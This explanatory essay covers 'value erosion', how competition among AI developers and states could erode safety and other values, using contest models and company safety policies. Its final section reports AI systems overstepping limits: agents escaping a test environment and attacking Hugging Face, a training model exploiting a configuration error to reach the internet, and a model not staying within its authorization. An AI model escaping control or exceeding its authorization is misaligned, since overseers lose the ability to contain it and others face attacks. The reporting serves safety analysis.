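# Value Erosion: How Competition Could Spoil the Future Even with Aligned AI

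## What value erosion means and where the idea comes from

Value erosion is the gradual loss of things worth having because parties that sacrifice them gain a competitive advantage. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term for the long-run danger that people might build very powerful AI, make it do what they want, avoid every sudden disaster, and still end up with a poor future because they could not stop competing with one another. They could lose familiar goods, such as privacy and leisure, as well as things nobody has yet had to defend, such as the ability of future workers to have any experiences at all.

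A short scenario from an online forum on AI risk shows the idea in its simplest form. AI improves slowly enough that many groups obtain very capable systems at about the same time. Making those systems do what their operators want turns out to be fairly easy. Nation states, or something like them, survive and keep competing for wealth. Wars sometimes destroy a state but never the world. Each group must put some of its resources into its army and its economic position before it can spend anything on what it cares about. That share keeps growing, because groups that fall behind lose their wealth or disappear. By the time humanity's descendants settle the galaxy, they spend close to 100 percent of their energy on competing.

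The person who posted this scenario called it confusing, and it is puzzling that the race speeds up. Every operator would rather spend less on competing and wants the race to slow down, and each has a brilliant AI assistant that serves it faithfully.

### Why obedient AI does not end the race

The groups in the scenario have *transformative AI*, which means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their systems also have *intent alignment*, which means they try to do what their operators want. An AI aligned in this sense isn't necessarily benevolent, since one operated by a general would try to win the general's war. Whether researchers will achieve intent alignment is a large question, but the scenario assumes they do in order to examine how much trouble would remain.

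A good deal is left, and the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, helps explain why. In this example, two countries, A and B, each have an income of 10 units a year. A country that restrains itself spends 1 unit on competing and has 9 left for whatever its people value, while a country that races spends 4 and has 6 left. If only one races, it also uses its advantage to take 5 units from the other. The table shows what each country has left to enjoy.

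| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A 9, B 9 | A 4, B 11 |
| **A races** | A 11, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B holds back, A gets 11 by racing and 9 by holding back. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 4 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 6 each, when they could have had 9 each by holding back. This is a *coordination failure*, an outcome that every party likes less than another one they could have reached together.

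Whatever B does, A gains 2 units by switching from restraint to racing, and B loses 5. B's loss is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision, so A's government has no reason to count it. Of the 5 units that B loses, 3 are used up by the extra racing and benefit nobody.

A faithful AI adviser does not change this outcome. If A's government asks its AI which policy will leave A's people with the most, the correct answer is still to race. An enforceable treaty would change the outcome. Suppose the two countries agree that whoever races pays a fine of 3 units to an outside body. If the other country holds back, a country now gets 8 by racing and 9 by holding back. If the other country races, it gets 3 by racing and 4 by holding back. Both therefore hold back, although their goals are the same as before. Powerful AI might well help people write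 and enforce such treaties, but the scenario assumes that the human ability to solve coordination problems stays at about its present level, and much of the argument depends on that assumption.

Unlike the game, the scenario unfolds over time. The spending needed to keep up rises from one generation to the next, and those who refuse to spend that much drop out, so competition changes who survives as well as how the survivors divide their budgets. People would not necessarily end up poor by present standards. If the economy grows a thousandfold while the share left for what people value falls from 90 percent to 1 percent, they still have about eleven times as much to spend on it as they had at the start. The loss in that case is relative to what the future could have been. The scenario would become worse than the present only if competition consumed resources faster than growth supplied them,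 or if it also destroyed goods that no amount of spending can replace.

### Dafoe's definition

In *AI governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) developed the idea of value erosion by generalizing a more familiar worry, that a company or country afraid of losing a race to build advanced AI has a reason to skimp on safety. Dafoe observed that the same reasoning applies to other human values. When competition is intense and keeping a value makes it harder to compete, decision makers have an incentive to give that value up. He offered privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as possible examples from today's global economy. In the long run, he wrote, competition could spread "forms of life", including countries, companies and autonomous AIs, that lock in bad values. *Lock-in* is a state in which some values or institutions become so secure that they last for a very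 long time.

Value erosion involves two claims. The first is that competition puts pressure on the people who make decisions. Something similar happens when a firm cuts costs to match a rival. The second, larger claim is about which countries, companies and machines will exist after a long period of such pressure. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, for instance if governments notice the damage and stop it in time.

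One reader of the essay objected that competition often raises safety, since car makers advertise it and parents pay extra for it. On this view, competition is harmful only when the harm falls on third parties, as when an AI system endangers people who never bought it. The reader also doubted the essay's examples, because many people willingly give up privacy for cheaper services, and the governments that invade it face little direct competition. Dafoe replied that he meant the developer's own safety, and perhaps the world's, not the customer's, and only the part of it that doesn't help to win. This usefully narrows the idea, since competition should protect a value to the extent that it helps competitors win and threaten only the rest. The reply does less to defend the examples, which illustrate what erosion might look like but can't establish whether competition caused it.

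Dafoe widened the definition in May 2022 in *AI Governance*, the first chapter of Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The earlier definition covered "any human value", while the new one covers anything of value. The danger is that the future drifts toward whatever is most adaptive under military and economic competition and away from what is good, whether for humanity "or in any other sense". The chapter also ties the idea to economics more firmly than the essay did, describing the losses as negative externalities of competition that global institutions could in principle govern. The obstacles Dafoe lists are fast-changing technology, uncertainty, parties with differing interests, the friction of bargaining, and above all rivalry between great powers, which answer to no higher authority.

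The chapter also gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who prepared talking points for an appearance before the US Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up the company, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese firms. In this example, competition from abroad puts pressure on the value of a competitive market at home. The example illustrates the reasoning well, but a prepared talking point is weak evidence that the reasoning governs policy. A company that wants to avoid being broken up will use whatever argument is available, and rivalry with China may have been a convenient one.

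Dafoe is unsure whether value erosion can be stopped. Because it is gradual, it may be easier to observe and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but people may also never become alarmed enough to act before the new arrangements are entrenched. He adds that the mechanisms need much more study.

### Older versions of the idea

The worry is older than the term "value erosion". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modeled a race to colonize space in which the colonists burn up resources to travel faster. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether competition among future minds might favor beings that lack everything we care about. Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) brought the theme to a wide readership online. Alexander collected cases in which everyone gives up something precious to stay in the competition and nobody ends up ahead,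 such as arms races and fish farms whose owners stop paying for filters and so pollute the lake they share. He personified the process as Moloch, the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrifice their children. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote of "greedy patterns", patterns of behavior that spread because they are good at gaining influence. Dafoe names Bostrom and Christiano as forerunners, together with Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about an economy of copied human minds working for bare subsistence, though Dafoe had noted in 2020 that Hanson doesn't tend to stress the loss of value in that world.

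### Wasteful competition and inherent disadvantage

These writers describe several different problems, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people too often conflate two of them, as in "Meditations on Moloch". He distinguishes competition that is merely wasteful from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage even when nobody wastes anything.

*Negative-sum competition* leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. The two countries in the table are in this position, as are real states that build large arsenals only because their rivals do. The solution is coordination. It is hard to achieve, but all the parties have a reason to want it, just as both countries in the table prefer 9 to 6. Carlsmith is optimistic that people will avoid many such traps, partly because better technology may help them make promises that others can trust.

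An *inherent disadvantage* is a handicap that comes from the content of an agent's values and remains when the waste is gone. At first sight, such handicaps shouldn't exist. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and one that wants to fill it with paperclips both need resources first. They can gather them by exactly the same methods and differ only when they decide what to build. Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is the general claim that agents with other values can copy any successful strategy for gaining influence.

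Carlsmith thinks the claim may well fail, and the agent that worries him most is the *power-maximizer*, which wants growth and resources for their own sake. Suppose country B is a power-maximizer that values only the units it spends on competing, not those it has left to enjoy. Mutual restraint then gives B 1 unit of what it wants, and a mutual race gives it 4. Country A would still like a treaty, but B has no reason to sign, because it wants the race that A regards as waste. The paperclip-maker would have signed, because units spent on the race can't become paperclips.

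More ordinary handicaps are also possible. An agent that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies freely, and an agent that must keep fragile human bodies alive has a vulnerability its enemies lack. How serious these handicaps are is an empirical question, and refusing to lie can also help an agent, since others are more willing to deal with someone they trust.

Coordination can still play a role against power-maximizers, because everyone else could agree to prevent such agents from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. Such an agreement would be a form of control by some parties over others, with the dangers that brings, rather than a bargain that benefits all sides. Carlsmith calls this scary but suspects that the best futures require a fair amount of it.

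### Labor, and the values that direct it

Carlsmith expects that as technology approaches its limits, biological humans will be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. He denies that human values will lose as a result, because he separates the labor, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children at night, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. The children do not have to be good at guarding. In the same way, AI systems might do all the work of trade and defense while human values direct them, and people might enjoy the proceeds away from the competition.

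Today the three usually go together, since most people work to support themselves and those close to them. Separating them completely would be new, and Carlsmith considers the resulting picture strange and open to many objections. He uses it to isolate the question of whether human ends could still lose even if the arrangement succeeds and tireless AI labor does pursue them.

Aligned AIs can still lose to competitors if their goals put them at a disadvantage. AI safety researchers call the extra cost of making an AI pursue the right goal an *alignment tax*. Carlsmith distinguishes the technical part of that cost from the part that comes from the goal itself. A firm pays the technical cost if honesty is difficult to train into its AI. It pays the other cost if training goes perfectly but its honest AI loses contracts to a rival's dishonest one. Better engineering can eliminate the technical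 cost, but the firm would still lose those contracts.

### How the worry differs from takeover and misuse

Most public discussion of catastrophic AI concerns takeover or misuse. In *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, Sam Clarke and a co-author define an AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. The opening scenario contains no such systems. Human groups and their descendants decide what their AIs do, but competition leaves them few decisions they could make differently without falling behind. Value erosion can still lead to a takeover, because safety is among the values that a race erodes, and developers who cut corners to keep up may build AI systems that later escape control.

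Dafoe distinguishes *structural risk* from misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and from accidents, where someone could have foreseen or prevented the harm. With structural risk, it is hard to find any one person or group at fault. He compares it to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, though no single person or group could have averted them by behaving better. Value erosion is a structural risk. Neither government in the table is malicious or careless, and a wiser leader of A would face the same four outcomes. A remedy therefore has to change the outcomes, as the fine of 3 units did, because better character or better engineering on one side will not be enough.

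Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, draws similar boundaries. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of other permanent destruction of humanity's potential.) Clarke separates value erosion from AI that seeks power against human wishes, and lists it among the ways humanity could get stuck in a condition far short of what it might have achieved. Two others are stable totalitarianism, in which a small group uses AI to control everyone else for a very long time, and what Clarke calls a "lame" future, in which people lock in mediocre values or institutions because they did not reflect enough.

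The three outcomes differ in who wants them. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's labels to describe totalitarianism as an enforced dystopia, the lame future as a desired one, and value erosion as an undesired one. The last label fits negative-sum competition exactly, since every party would prefer a different outcome. It fits a world of power-maximizers less well, because they would have the future they wanted, and only those who had lost to them, if any were left, would call it undesired.

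## How a race makes each party give up what it values

The two countries in the previous section could only race or hold back, but governments and companies usually choose how much to spend on winning. Economists model that choice as a *contest*, a game in which each party spends resources to increase its chance of winning a prize or its share of one. The simplest contest shows how much of the prize the competition consumes.

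### The basic contest

Suppose that n identical parties compete for a prize worth V. Each party's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If the other parties together spend S, a party that spends c ends up with

V × c/(c + S) − c.

One more unit of spending costs 1 and brings in extra prize worth V × S/(c + S)². The party keeps spending more as long as the extra prize is worth more than 1, so it stops where V × S/(c + S)² = 1. Since the parties are identical, they all settle on the same amount. That makes S equal to (n − 1)c and total spending equal to nc, and substituting these into the equation gives

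c = V(n − 1)/n².

All n parties together therefore spend V(n − 1)/n.

If the prize is worth 100, two parties will each spend 25, which uses up half its value. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone. A party that cut its spending to 15 would keep 22.5 instead of 25, and one that raised it to 35 would keep about 23.3. Ten parties would each spend 9, or 90 in total. Each would receive 10 and keep 1, though all could have kept 10 by agreeing to spend nothing and divide the prize equally. But the agreement collapses if it can't be enforced, because a party that spends even a little while the others spend nothing takes the whole prize.

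*Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (2018) explains that the formula can be read in two ways. Spending can get a party a share of the prize, as when companies divide a market, or a chance of winning all of it, as in a race to be first. The algebra is the same in both cases if the parties care only about their average result.

The waste shrinks when one party is far ahead. Suppose two parties compete for a prize worth V, and each unit the leader spends counts as k units. Both then spend Vk/(1 + k)². If the prize is worth 100 and k is 9, each party spends 9 and the leader takes 90 percent of the prize. Their total spending is 18, compared with 50 if they were evenly matched, because the trailing party has little chance of gaining much and so poses little threat to the leader.

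Waste also shrinks when effort hardly affects the outcome. This can be modeled by raising each party's spending to a power r before calculating the shares, which makes total spending r × V(n − 1)/n. With two parties, total spending is only 5 percent of the prize's value at r = 0.1 and all of it at r = 2. At r = 0 the contest is a lottery, so nobody spends anything. Above r = 2 the formula no longer applies, because the parties would do better to stay out. In the extreme case, the highest spender takes the whole prize and the losers don't recover what they spent. The parties then choose their spending at random. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* shows that their total spending is on average no more than the prize is worth, but exceeds it in 44 to 50 percent of cases, depending on how many parties compete.

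Dafoe describes competitive pressure as a slope, which is how much a party's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more and its rival does not. The slope is flat when luck decides the winner, or when a party is far ahead or far behind. It is steep when rivals are level and effort affects who wins, and this is when a race makes them give up the most of what they value.

These results depend on pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the prize is fixed and that spending does nothing except help to win it. But an AI company's research budget also produces useful products, so only part of it is waste. The results also assume that the whole prize is contested. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that much of economics studies situations in which property rights are well defined and people trade voluntarily. Wealth that nobody can seize is not part of V, and its owners can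 enjoy it without competing for it.

People disagree about whether AI offers a single great prize. Critics writing in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argue that the race has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover ahead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, see stronger advantages for the first mover. Its users supply data that improve the product, its own AI helps to build the next model, and customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. If the critics are right, a lead is worth less than talk of a race suggests. But companies could still go on competing, spending every year to win a share of that year's profits.

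The formula also gives a constant share of waste, whereas in the previous section's forum scenario the share keeps growing. For the share to grow, something else must change, such as the number of rivals or how much spending affects the outcome.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

In the basic contest the parties give up money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams give up safety instead. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

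A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5 scores 0.7 and loses to a team with capability 1 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.8. The winner's AI then has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so the most capable team usually wins when μ is large, but a less capable team can often win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

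Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the gain is s × e × ε/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the cost balance at

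s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity brings both teams to full safety.

Knowledge changes these choices. A team that knows only its own capability picks a safety level in proportion to it, so weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks only at its lead over the second team and drops its precautions when the lead is small. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

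| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 2, five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 10, two teams** | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| **μ = 10, five teams** | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. The exception is when μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

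In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. Public knowledge is especially dangerous when skill matters a lot, because the winner can then be reckless whenever the top two teams are close, even if they are both strong. At low enmity, however, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent if both capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own.

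### What rivals know

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* decides once, and the highest score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, a higher score improves the odds of winning, and a parameter called *decisiveness* sets by how much. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is so high that a small lead nearly settles the race. Otherwise openness is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. The earlier warning about openness therefore holds only for close, hostile and predictable races.

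Knowing a rival's capabilities can also help sustain restraint when firms can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further beyond what that research can handle. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, self-interest alone can sustain a slower pace, and a permanent race is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

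*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, presents a companion model in which each firm would stop if the other did but is unsure whether the other is rational. Prompt news that a rival has stopped generally helps, because a firm that stops can expect the other to follow. But if each firm has only moderate trust that the other is rational, faster news can at first make things worse by tempting both to wait for the other to go first. This conflicts less with *Racing to the Precipice* than it seems to, because that paper considers firms that know a rival's strength before making a single irreversible choice, while *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that can see a rival's restraint and respond to it.

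### Leaders, safety research and the number of rivals

In the basic contest, a large lead reduces the waste. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that its effect on shared risk depends on how capable the laggard is and how hostile the two sides are. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time and decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't cut corners, and risk rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because that is its best chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard no longer needs to cut corners.

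Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon with a 5 percent risk of disaster or a more powerful version with a 30 percent risk, and it chooses the cautious one. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version to 15 percent. If the state switches to the powerful version as a result, the research has tripled the actual risk from 5 to 15 percent. Economists call this *risk compensation*. The research would lower the risk if it brought the powerful version below 5 percent, or if the state were already using the powerful version. Because of this second case, they expect safety advances to help more reliably among bitter enemies.

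Risk compensation can also be partial. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In its illustrative scenario, racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower that chance to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed. Because they respond by putting more computing power into capability research, it falls only to 66 percent. Most of the benefit survives here, so the argument against safety research is weaker than the weapon example alone would suggest.

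In most of the newer models, adding rivals makes the outcome worse. In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split a limited budget between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts its resources toward speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer any catastrophe the others cause, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

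Bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner in this model. They can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend part of the money on precautions, but less safe when there are many. Limiting every developer's resources could therefore make the outcome less safe in a concentrated industry.

### Is the real fault an externality?

All these models assume that precautions slow a competitor down. The reader of Dafoe's essay who cited car makers' safety advertising thought this assumption was often false and blamed externalities instead. The reader wrote that AI safety would not be a big problem if AGI could kill only its developers and their customers.

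Another participant in the discussion replied that car makers took decades to make seat belts standard. The objector answered that buyers hadn't wanted them, since only 2 percent of Ford's customers took the $27 seat belt option. On this view, buyers may have chosen poorly, but competition didn't force them to, because it gave them as much safety as they were willing to pay for.

Dafoe limits his claim to the part of safety that doesn't help a competitor win. He says greater pressure drives some competitors out, while the rest put more into winning and less into everything else they care about. He agrees that harm to outsiders can make this much worse, but he thinks it can happen even when no outsiders are harmed, because people can rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up in an intense contest.

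The basic contest supports him, because ten parties use up 90 percent of the prize even though none of them harms bystanders or makes others bear its spending. *Racing to the Precipice* also supports him in the case of full enmity, where a disaster leaves the losing teams no worse off because they regard the winner's success as equally bad. Yet two teams with μ = 1 accept a 50 percent chance of disaster, which gives each an expected value of one quarter, when full safety would have given it one half.

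Making companies pay for the damage they do might therefore not be enough. Choi and colleagues consider firms that can release an AI product at once or test it first. They find a level of legal liability that would lead a single firm to release at the socially best time. Under the same rule, two competing firms can still release too early, since the first to release wins more of the market. Competition can also cause too much delay, because if the two products probably share the same flaws, each firm may wait for the other to try its product on the public.

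Gan quantifies the two explanations with a model in which each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others and also gains from getting ahead. Ending the competition for the lead alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. Making each lab count all the danger its research creates alone lowers it to 33 percent, and a common rule that removes both problems lowers it to 6 percent. Ending the competition accounts for 91 percent of the possible improvement if done first and 39 percent if done second, because each problem magnifies the other. These figures don't establish how much each problem matters in reality, because Gan assumed how fast the labs race and then chose the strength of the competition to fit that speed. They do show that an economist can accept the objector's externality and still find a large role for competition.

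An experiment has also examined races in which the danger falls only on the person who takes the risk, as an earlier AI race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), assumed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

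Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they found that players took more risks when they were falling behind and after their rival had taken risks. This loosely fits Dafoe's account, but every participant faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk the same people would have taken alone.

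The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests because, as Dafoe himself points out, a contest has its own externality, the loss that each party's effort inflicts on its rivals. The objector is right to blame externalities if the term includes harm to rivals as well as bystanders. Companies in ordinary markets also take business from rivals, but a car maker that does so by building a safer car benefits the buyer, while competing for a fixed prize brings no such benefit to anyone.

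The objector argues that competition threatens the values of people outside the transaction, such as neighbors who never bought the dangerous product and future generations who cannot buy anything. On this view, customers' own safety is fairly secure if they can recognize it and will pay for it. If they knowingly trade privacy for a cheaper service, they have not lost it to competition.

In Dafoe's account, those outsiders are at risk too, and so are things the competitors themselves value, such as the leisure of a company's staff, the comforts a country's citizens give up to pay for its army, and a leader's scruples about taking a certain risk. On this account, customers' privacy is at risk only if companies that respect it lose to companies that don't. A good reputation or a healthy workforce is safer, but only while it helps a competitor win. An employer who no longer needs workers has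 one less reason to care about their health.

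## How AI developers and AI models have behaved under competition

In contest models, close rivals give up precautions that don't help them win. The AI industry is an early test of this prediction because several companies publish the precautions they promise to take against catastrophic risks, along with each revision. Anyone can compare the versions to see whether a promise came to depend on what rivals do.

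### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level, and during development if a model reaches the Critical level. It promised to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards for the Critical level.

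The framework also covers the case where a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of risk, but only after rigorously confirming that the rival had done this and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

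The clause has a sensible rationale. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's system, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm but have the same drawbacks. But the clause also makes one company's carelessness a reason for others to relax their safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI required 8, and a rival released a system at 3. OpenAI could then drop to anything above 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall danger should prevent such a drop if it matters, but OpenAI itself judges whether it does. Several companies could each correctly find that relaxing their own safeguards adds little danger, even if the combined increase is large.

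Competition doesn't explain every reduction in these documents. The same revision removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, from the risks that the framework covers, and OpenAI's stated reasons did not involve rivals. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions.

### What Anthropic promised and how the promise changed

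Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, started with a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment applied whatever other developers did, but Anthropic could revise it and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar promise.

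In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate what the company plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide recommendations. The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

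The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that could take over the work of large research teams. For such systems, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, test its models' behavior and publish the findings. It expects to lead the industry but won't guarantee that it can reach the recommended standard alone.

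An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The last row of the table below describes a situation the appendix does not cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
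| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and careless | No specific commitment |

Contest models predict the greatest loss of safety in the last situation, where none of Anthropic's listed commitments apply. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause even then, and in the July version it promises to "strongly consider" doing so. This still leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment at the time, when the pressure to continue would be strongest.

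The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks rivals already create, it must publish a comparison with those rivals. When that argument plays a major role, both its board and a separate supervisory trust must approve the report. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the dangers than under the older policy, even though the company has promised less about how it will respond.

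One Anthropic executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as abandoning earlier commitments and as a matter of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, argued that making such specific commitments had been a mistake.

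This is the evidence from company policies that best fits Dafoe's account, because Anthropic names competition as its reason for giving up a promise. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the promise before any rival had forced it to. This is consistent with the theory, since competing firms act on what they expect others to do. But competition may not be the real reason. Anthropic also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid, and a fast-growing company has commercial motives for keeping its options open. Any developer could use the same argument while sincerely believing that it is the careful one.

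### Delays that companies accepted

A company that has refused to promise to act alone can still do so. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this form of training, a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and research delays, and a monitoring system that added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitored. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,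 called for shared safety standards but promised to "act unilaterally in the meantime".

The August pause also tested OpenAI's 2025 promise. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which it confirmed on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. In August it suspended a significant share of its work on Astra but let some continue in environments that met its new security standards. OpenAI therefore accepted a real setback when the promise became hard to keep, though it decided for itself which safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

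On September 20, a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and started again on October 1. The models now train on stored copies of web pages, with no live internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for each stage from training to release, including a written argument for a model's safety and a review before the model moves to the next stage.

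While training was paused, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that a model must stay within its authorization but must not give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models but did not stay within its authorization well enough. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI sacrificed a commercial advantage for safety. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for this but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide.

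In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to help improve later models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may have chosen a shorter period because it was acting alone, though Amodei said it might extend that period.

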